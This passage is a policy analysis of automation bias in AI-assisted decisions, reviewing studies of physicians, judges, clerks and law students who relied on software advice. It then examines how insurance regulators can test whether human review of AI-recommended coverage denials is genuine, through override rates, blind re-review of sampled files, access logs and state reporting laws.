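*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in gave the first group an average score of 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average drop on those cases was about 28 points.

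The software was optional, and only about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors. The trial measured how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians recorded an answer, then saw the software's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

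In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the software was wrong. Physicians kept the correct answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the software's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already leaned towards the software's answer may have judged its sources more generously. The result is still worrying for coverage decisions, because a recommendation to deny will often cite a guideline.

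Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers use different denominators. The 17 correct answers that physicians abandoned for the software's wrong ones are 35% of the cases in which the physician was right and the software wrong, but only 2% of all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right and there was no error to catch.

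The same problem affects *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports that pathologists who used the software became less accurate in only 0.6% of 5,264 readings. The software was wrong in just 120 of those readings. In 12 of the 120, a pathologist did worse by adopting its error. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of those in which the software was wrong. A low overall figure can therefore mean that the software was rarely wrong, even if the readers were not especially alert.

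### Professionals who reject good advice

Reviewers can also fail by overruling software that is right. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, found signs of both problems in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well.

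Some participants decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair system and the generic one, even though the researchers had disclosed the generic system's bias in advance. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system showed no such tendency, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women, so human oversight did not remove the system's bias.

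But the professionals often did not follow the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever system they had. Their preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias.

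In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the AI's predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

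Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. The second mistake could easily occur in utilization review. If a physician and a program both rely on billing records that omit privately paid physiotherapy, their agreement adds little evidence that the patient never had it.

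A 2024 trial with 50 physicians had a similar result. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a chatbot had a median diagnostic score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could have been due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, yet physicians with access to it gained almost nothing.

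Judges who decide on bail often see a risk score for the defendant and may override its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied real bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Review rules are meant to get physicians to use a patient's record in the same way.

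### Court files: an experiment in which review worked

The experiment closest to an insurer's file review took place in a law school. If a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but it should first check that the creditor's papers meet certain legal requirements. Debtors respond to only 6% of debt-collection suits in the Los Angeles court, so the court staff's check is usually the only one, just as the insurer's first review is the only one for most denials. Staff spend about four minutes on each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases that creditors had won by default and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

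In one experiment, 66 law students were trained to check real files, which averaged about 55 pages. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Half of the students also saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the relevant pages. These students were right 5.3 percentage points more often than the others and needed about a quarter less time. In 18 evaluations, the creditor had requested more than its original complaint allowed. Students with the AI caught 94% of these errors, and students without it caught 61%.

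The students caught most of the software's errors, though they accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the software alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Worledge and colleagues suggest that such tools work best when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. A student can confirm the date of a debtor's last payment in seconds once the software points to the right page. The insurance equivalent would be a link to the note recording six weeks of physiotherapy. It is less clear that links would help a physician decide whether a history of cancer justifies an exception to the guideline.

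### From flight simulators to the 2024 meta-analysis

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued after experiments with simulated flights in the 1990s that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed work from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained the bias as a problem of attention. A busy person stops checking the machine because other tasks need attention.

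Later medical experiments showed that expertise helps people catch a machine's errors but does not ensure that they will. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The effect is much larger than in Chanda's study, possibly because these radiologists saw the suggestion before committing to an answer.

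In 2022, Ben Green used such findings to criticize the law. Green argued that governments require people to oversee algorithms on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do so. In the passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green adds that these policies can make things worse by lending legitimacy to flawed software. An agency might reject an inaccurate program if it had to run without human review, but adopt it because an official will check the results. When the program then causes harm, the agency can blame the official.

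Later evidence supports only part of this critique. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination was on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues add that the losses occurred in decision-making tasks, and that combining the two tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people and improve it when the people were better.

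The value of review therefore depends on the alternative. A physician with software will probably do better than an unaided physician, but adding a physician to very accurate software may lower accuracy. Green's strongest point applies in both cases. Legislators who rely on a reviewer to correct bad software should first find out whether reviewers can do so.

### Override rates outside the laboratory

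Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a publication on technology and rights, the software scored personal data and answers from an interview with a clerk. The Labour Ministry intended the profile as advice, and clerks could change it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics suggesting that clerks changed it in just under one case in 100.

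That override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that people reverse, is weak evidence on its own because the profiles may usually have been right. The clerks' reasons are more informative. Most lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared repercussions from their supervisors. UnitedHealth's staff allegedly faced the same pressures, and a law that merely lets a person disagree with the software does not remove either one.

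Researchers learn more about human review when they know which outputs were wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had misread as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians caught the error in about three-quarters of the cases. They accepted the wrong reading in the rest, and 10% of the patients received unnecessary drugs.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a recent trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments. Researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy the assessment wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

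### Conditions that improve a review

Access to information about the case is the best-supported condition for effective human review. Agarwal and colleagues varied this access in a controlled experiment and found that clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy, while AI predictions did not. This finding supports laws such as California's, which require a reviewer to consider the patient's history.

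The software's explanation is a poor substitute for the record. *From model failure to system harm* reports an experiment with 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Links to the original documents seem more useful, as the court experiment shows, but citations that only appeared to support the answer misled Chanda's physicians. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the original text cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

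Nobody can read a medical record in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors allegedly averaged, but there is little evidence on how much time is enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, but it seemed to make their estimates less accurate when they did. The law students had more than twice as long per case as court staff, so their results may not hold at the court's usual pace.

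Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the software's output has mixed support as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. The physicians in Chanda's study recorded their answers first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones. However, recording initial answers also leaves evidence of deference, which Chanda and colleagues needed to count those 17.

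Reviewers probably must have the authority to disagree, but none of these experiments randomly gave it to some reviewers and not others. The evidence comes from the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors and from interviews with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. So a reviewer with full legal authority may still defer to what the company seems to want.

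The evidence for giving reviewers feedback is weaker. The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, which is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. An insurer would also have to choose the feedback carefully, because reviewers scored on agreement with the software would learn to agree with it.

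The evidence is better for warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how reliable three other AI models rated the advice. That group scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The group saw both aids, so the effect of each one is unknown.

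### How far the findings apply to insurers

None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Insurance reviewers very likely miss errors too, because people in medicine, banking, hiring and law all missed some of the errors they were supposed to catch. However, the percentages from these experiments don't apply to insurance reviewers.

The participants had more time than many insurance reviewers seem to get. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and they knew researchers would score their work. They also had no reason to prefer one answer, whereas an insurer usually saves money when its reviewer agrees with a recommendation to deny. For both reasons, the experiments probably make human review look better than it is at an insurer that pressures its staff.

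Other differences could make the participants look worse than insurance reviewers. Reviewers see the same kinds of request every day and may know the software's weak points better than a newcomer does. The effect of the error rate is less clear. In two of the trials, researchers planted errors in half of the cases, far more than any insurer would knowingly tolerate. Seeing that many errors may have made participants suspicious, while a reviewer who sees one a week may stop looking, so this difference could bias the results in either direction.

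Medical necessity is also harder to score than a diagnosis. The researchers knew the correct answers, but two careful physicians can disagree about whether a patient needs another week in a nursing facility. Reviewers may defer to the machine more readily when no answer is plainly wrong.

The quality of unaided review matters too. Jude Odu, who once worked in appeals and denials at UnitedHealthcare, recalls that before AI, nurses and a medical director would discuss a case for "maybe 30 seconds" before the director denied it (WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions* (2026)). This is one person's memory. But if such reviews were common, good software that pointed reviewers to the right page of the record could improve on them, as it did for the law students.

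Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most chest X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This resembles workflow E, in which software approves the clear requests and a clinician decides the rest unaided. The calculation is for a different task and an older image classifier, so it can't show that workflow E is best for insurers. But it gives some reason to doubt that showing a reviewer more software output always helps.

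## How a regulator can test whether review is real

Researchers who know which recommendations were wrong can measure how many of those errors reviewers catch. An insurance regulator usually doesn't know this, and a signed denial looks the same whether the physician studied the file or approved a list of denials. The regulator therefore needs evidence of what the reviewer did and whether the resulting denials were right.

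### Two insurers with the same override rate

The override rate is easy to collect if an insurer's system stores both the software's recommendation and the final decision. But insurers with the same rate can have very different results. In an example with invented numbers, software at each of two insurers, Alder and Birch, recommends 10,000 denials, and reviewers reverse 2% of them.

| | Alder | Birch |
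|---|---|---|
| Software's recommendations to deny | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers reverse | 200 (all) | 200 (a tenth) |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful denials that remain | 0 | 1,800 |

The rates match because the override rate combines how often the software is wrong with how often reviewers notice:

*override rate* = (*error rate* × *catch rate*) + (*share of correct recommendations* × *share of those reversed*)

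The error rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and the catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reverse. Reviewers in this example never reverse a correct recommendation, so the last term is zero. Alder's override rate is 2% × 100% and Birch's is 20% × 10%, so both are 2%.

Reviewers who never open a file could produce the same figure. If Birch's staff reversed 2% of recommendations at random, they would catch 40 of the 2,000 errors, reverse 160 correct recommendations and leave 1,960 wrongful denials. Insurers could therefore easily meet a legal minimum for the override rate without reviewing anything, and the minimum would penalise insurers with accurate software. Still, a rate of zero across thousands of cases is a good reason to investigate.

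### Blind re-review of a random sample

A regulator could tell Alder from Birch by having independent clinicians decide some of the cases again. It would draw 200 files at random from the 9,800 denials that each insurer's reviewers upheld. The clinicians would see the patient's record and the coverage criteria, but not the software's output or the insurer's decision.

At Birch, 1,800 of the 9,800 upheld denials are wrongful, or 18.4%, so the clinicians should find about 37 in the sample, compared with none at Alder. Birch's number would vary by chance, usually between 26 and 47, but the regulator could still tell the two insurers apart. If the clinicians also check the 200 reversals, the regulator can estimate the error rate and the catch rate separately.

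Even if a regulator found no errors in 200 files, about 1.5% of Alder's upheld denials could still plausibly be wrongful, which is nearly 150 patients. A larger sample would narrow the range of plausible error rates.

Disagreement among careful physicians about medical necessity is a harder problem. If the clinicians mistakenly objected to 5% of sound denials, they would flag about ten files at Alder, where every denial was right. To reduce these errors, the regulator could give each file to two clinicians separately and count a denial as wrongful only if both reject it. It could also mix in approved requests, so that the clinicians don't know that the insurer denied every case they see. And it should note which records the insurer had when it decided, because a denial may look wrong only because of a document that arrived later.

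A thorough review takes an insurer far more time than a nominal one. At 1.2 seconds each, the average alleged at Cigna, 10,000 reviews take about 3.3 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 1,667 hours, or roughly ten months of one physician's full-time work. A regulator can check that work in a small fraction of the time. At ten minutes per file, re-reviewing a sample of 200 takes about 33 hours, or 67 if two clinicians review each file.

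Insurance regulators already examine samples of files in other kinds of insurance. PBS News' *California penalizes State Farm over its handling of insurance claims* (2026) describes complaints about how the insurer handled claims from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. After those complaints, California's insurance department reviewed 220 of about 11,300 home insurance claims. It alleged 398 violations in 114 of the claims it reviewed, according to S&P Global. The investigators checked for delays and underpayment, which takes no medical judgement. A blind re-review of health insurance denials would need clinicians, but it would not need a much larger sample.

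### What logs and written reasons reveal

Access logs can help explain the results of a re-review. A log could record which documents the reviewer opened, for how long, and whether the software's recommendation was already on the screen. If a physician denied 60 requests in a minute and opened no records, the log would be strong evidence that the physician signed off on them as a batch.

Logs are much weaker evidence that a review was good. A physician can leave a file open for ten minutes while doing something else, and an experienced one may need only a minute for a simple case. If regulators set a minimum time, insurers could comply by having reviewers wait before submitting their decisions.

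From January 2027, a Colorado law will require insurers to ensure that their AI systems keep "documentation, audit logs, and model-governance records" to demonstrate compliance. The law doesn't define an audit log or mention how long a reviewer spends on a file. A regulator could still argue that the logs must cover the human review, because the insurer must demonstrate compliance with the whole section, including its ban on denials without human review and approval.

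Colorado insurers must also tell regulators in writing where they use AI in the process, what qualifications the reviewer has and whether a person must approve a denial. An inspector could compare this intended procedure with the logs to see whether staff follow it.

Written reasons can show whether the reviewer engaged with the patient's case. "Does not meet criteria" could describe any denied request, but a physician who writes that a past cancer doesn't justify an early scan because a recent scan was clear has apparently considered the difficult point in the case. If hundreds of letters share the same paragraph, the reviewers may have added nothing to the software's output. But software can now write a different, plausible paragraph for every patient, so an inspector has to compare the reasons with the file and check in particular whether they answer the argument the patient's doctor made.

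Several laws require insurers to disclose the reviewer's qualifications. In Iowa, the insurer must attest to them in writing to the requesting doctor, according to the National Law Review article. A Washington denial letter must give the credentials and specialty of the provider who had "clinical oversight" of the decision. This helps expose a reviewer from the wrong field, but a well-qualified physician can still sign a batch of decisions without reviewing each one.

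### What insurers have to report

Washington has the most direct reporting rule on AI. Its larger health insurers must tell the insurance commissioner each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials were "aided by artificial intelligence". The first reports were due on October 1, 2026, and no figures appear to be public yet. State law requires the commissioner to publish trends in total requests, approvals and denials, but does not clearly require publishing the AI percentage.

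The law doesn't define "aided". One insurer might count only denials that software recommended, while another might include every case in which software sorted the request or summarised the record. Fixed billing rules may not count under the law's narrow definition of AI. The first reports cover the previous plan year, before Washington's duty to examine the patient's history took effect.

Even a precise percentage of denials aided by software couldn't distinguish workflow C, in which the insurer expects agreement, from workflow D, in which the clinician judges independently, because it counts denials from both. An insurer at 90% might have careful physicians using a useful tool, while clinicians at an insurer at 5% might sign off on all of those denials in batches. The percentage is more useful for choosing which insurers to audit, especially if it rises sharply along with the number of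 denials.

Maryland's rule is broader. Since October 2025, insurers have had to state in their quarterly reports whether they used AI, an algorithm or any other software tool in making denials, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances*. The Maryland General Assembly's wording should cover simple billing rules, but it may also lead insurers to answer "yes" for nearly every denial. Kwei, an official at the Insurance Administration, explains in *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* that the agency's public dashboard lets people compare denials by company and type of service, but Kwei gives no figures on AI.

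Federal rules now require many insurers to publish their overall denial rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) warns that the data have limitations and that consumers may struggle to interpret them. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that insurers' 2025 rates ranged from 2% to 25%. An insurer with a 25% rate may be refusing necessary care, or it may require authorization only for services that doctors often overuse. Reading a sample of the insurer's files would help a regulator tell which.

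### Inspection powers and enforcement to date

Regulators in Texas, California, Maryland and Nebraska can go beyond these reports and audit an insurer's software. Washington's law lets the state audit an insurer's "policies and procedures" for using AI. Inspectors who read only those documents could find no fault in Birch's written policy and miss all 1,800 wrongful denials.

Under a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, regulators may also ask insurers about the outcomes of their AI systems and request information on testing and audits, including for systems that outside vendors supply. KFF reports that at least 25 states have issued guidance based on the bulletin.

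NAIC has also drafted a standard tool for examining insurers' AI. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Iowa and Maryland, joined a trial planned for March to September 2026, according to Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. In July, NAIC (2026) said states could use the tool in formal examinations, separate surveys or both. By August, NAIC had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (*Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). NAIC scheduled a decision on adopting it for November (NAIC, 2026). The states rely on their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential, so patients may never learn what the regulators found.

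As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced an audit or penalty under the new state laws on AI in coverage decisions. Most of those laws are less than two years old, and some have not yet taken effect. Regulators may also be conducting confidential examinations.

Regulators have penalised similar conduct under older laws. Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states* reports that California fined Cigna $500,000 in September 2025 for denying claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgement. The fine was for violating ordinary utilization review law, so the state did not have to prove anything about AI. The finding closely resembles the allegations about PxDx, though it may not have concerned that system.

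The fine is about a fifth of what Cigna expected to save each year by adding a single nerve test to the PxDx list. In another case that wasn't about AI, the Washington state Office of the Insurance Commissioner fined the insurer Regence BlueShield $100,000 in 2025 for wrongly denying 954 claims, or about $105 per claim.

Some penalties are heavier. Compliance Today (2026) lists monetary penalties of up to $100,000 in Texas, where a regulator can also suspend or revoke a licence. Rhode Island can fine a review company up to $50,000 per violation. If each wrongful denial counted as a violation, the 37 in Birch's sample could bring fines of up to $1.85 million. Losing a licence would be a greater threat to most insurers, but regulators may hesitate to take one away from a company that covers a large part of the state.

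### Appeals and external review

Some critics would put less effort into regulating the first review and more into correcting its results. Ziegler, in *AI-Generated Denials*, a *Columbia Law Review* note on Medicare Advantage, argues that federal rules overemphasise procedure before a denial and lack enforcement. Ziegler recommends that insurers disclose more denial data and write more specific denial letters, and that the government help patients appeal.

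Appeals are useful because someone looks again at the patient's actual need for care. But few patients file them, and those who do aren't a random sample, so reversal rates can't replace an audit. If patients appealed Birch's wrongful denials at the overall Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5% and won every time, they would correct 207 of the 1,800. Better letters and more help could raise that number considerably, but people who are ill would still have to do the work of appealing.

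An appeal may also come too late or fail. Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case, alleges that her insurer stopped paying for a nursing facility ten days after she arrived, when she couldn't walk unaided. She appealed immediately and lost the next day. She went home, fell three days later and returned to hospital with a severe brain bleed. If her account is accurate, the insurer's quick second review failed to correct the first.

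External review avoids that problem because the reviewer doesn't work for the insurer. In Washington, independent reviewers can disregard a plan's own standard of medical necessity if it is unreasonable or conflicts with sound medical evidence. They must decide urgent cases within 72 hours. If the dispute is over ending care the patient already receives, the insurer must keep providing it on request until the reviewer decides, but a patient who loses may have to pay for it.

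Washington's law also lets these reviewers notify the commissioner if they find a pattern of substandard or egregious conduct. A reviewer who repeatedly finds evidence of cancer that the insurer's physicians missed could prompt an audit. But notification is optional, and reviewers can see a pattern only if enough patients appeal.

### Approving the software before insurers use it

A regulator could instead test the software before it affects any patient. This would reduce the error rate and make the outcome depend less on the reviewer. Suppose testing forced Birch to switch to a version that was wrong in 2% of cases, while its reviewers still caught only a tenth of the errors. They would catch 20 of 200, leaving 180 wrongful denials instead of 1,800. The override rate would fall to 0.2%, which might look worse to an inspector even though patients were much better off.

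Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, set out a detailed version of this idea in 2026. Monahan (2026) summarises it in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, a favourable review of Oliva's article. States would regulate coverage algorithms as products, much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates high-risk medical devices. Vendors would have to validate an algorithm before anyone used it, and the state would monitor it afterwards. New Algorithm Policy Offices, staffed by data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers, would run the system. Patients could sue over violations.

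Oliva places the duties on software vendors partly so that the rules can apply to self-insured plans despite ERISA. States already regulate products and services that those plans buy, such as pharmacy services, and Oliva argues that an algorithm is no different. Oliva concedes that courts might disagree, but says the law would still cover other plans, including Medicaid managed care and Medicare Advantage. The claim about Medicare Advantage seems optimistic, given how the UnitedHealth plaintiffs' state-law claims fared.

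Validation also needs a set of correct answers. If a vendor tests its software against an insurer's past decisions, software that repeats old wrongful denials will score well. To get correct answers, clinicians would have to judge a sample of cases without relying on the past decisions, which is the same work as a blind re-review.

A regulator approving a product in advance can't know how an insurer will use it. A length-of-stay forecast might pass every test of accuracy and then become a target that staff have to meet. An insurer could also change the threshold at which the software recommends a denial. Oliva's monitoring after approval could catch some of this, provided it covers the insurer's decisions as well as the vendor's software.

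Insurers and vendors may object that requiring approval for algorithms would stifle innovation. Oliva answers that if validation makes a clinically unsound algorithm uneconomical, the rule has succeeded. This is a good reply for software that recommends denials, but it is less convincing for software that only approves requests, where a long approval process would delay a benefit to patients and prevent few serious errors.

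### The Medicaid commission's recommendations

Medicaid regulators often know little about the software their insurers use. The Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress, interviewed states, insurers, vendors and patient advocates for *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). No state reported collecting data on the use and effects of automation, or planning to. States might notice automation only if it visibly changed their denial figures. One advocate described a coding error in a state's algorithm that had led to denials for many people.

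The commission made four recommendations in June 2026:

- Federal guidance should clarify that in Medicaid managed care, a person with appropriate expertise must review and authorize every medical-necessity denial, and that software alone may not deny care.
- A new federal rule should require an expert to make these denials where states pay for care directly, since no such rule exists there.
- Federal guidance should explain how states can use their existing oversight, such as annual reports and external quality reviews, to monitor automation.
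- States should change their contracts so that insurers disclose how they use automation, including how they test and oversee it.

The Congressional Budget Office expects neither of the two recommendations on denials to affect direct federal Medicaid spending. They may change little, because the insurers that MACPAC interviewed said people already review their denials. MACPAC acknowledges that human review may not protect patients if the reviewers are careless or biased by how the software presents information, but its recommendations don't set a standard for how thorough the review must be.

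The recommendation on existing oversight has more potential. States must already hire outside organisations to review Medicaid insurers' performance, but federal guidance doesn't require those organisations to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate. If they also reviewed a blind sample of denials, states could measure wrongful denials without creating a new agency. This would also fill a gap in the research, since MACPAC found no study comparing the rate of wrongful denials with and without automation.

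### The voluntary pledge, a year later

In June 2025, insurers offered the federal government a set of promises as an alternative or supplement to new rules. About 50 plans signed, including the six largest publicly traded companies, according to Fierce Healthcare. They promised to require prior authorization for fewer services, answer faster, explain denials clearly and have medical professionals review denials made on clinical grounds. They also agreed to honour existing authorizations for 90 days when a patient changes insurer.

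Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, said at the time that "the pledge is not a mandate", according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. He also said the government would evaluate progress and indicated that public dashboards would follow. A year later, Sausser and Rayasam found no dashboards, and federal officials did not answer their questions about how the government was holding insurers accountable.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says insurers have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, a reduction of 11%. This is the industry's main evidence of progress, but AHIP did not specify which services were involved or how the cuts differed between companies. If the figure is accurate, many patients have avoided a delay and the risk of a denial before treatment, but an insurer can still refuse to pay afterwards. A New York woman received a bill of more than $12,000 for addiction treatment her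 insurer had approved in advance. The insurer said the care differed from what it had authorized.

Insurers have made uneven progress on technology. Eight signatories didn't join an April 2026 update on electronic requests, though one of them later said it would. In November, few insurers were ready to handle requests electronically by the federal deadline of January 1, 2027 (Heath, 2026, *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*). In an American Medical Association survey, only a third of doctors expected the pledge to bring meaningful change (Henry, *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*).

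The promise of clinical review is the most relevant to automated denials and the hardest to assess. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* points out that AHIP itself called such review an "existing norm", so insurers may not have had to change anything. The 11% figure measures how many authorizations insurers stopped requiring, not how clinicians review the rest. An insurer could keep the promise by having physicians review cases carefully or, on a generous reading of "review", by having them sign off on cases in batches.

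In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers made a similar commitment to reform prior authorization in their self-insured plans, which cover millions of people (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*). ERISA already requires employers to monitor the companies that run their plans. An employer could use its contract to demand access logs and an independent re-review of a few hundred denials a year, without waiting for a regulator.
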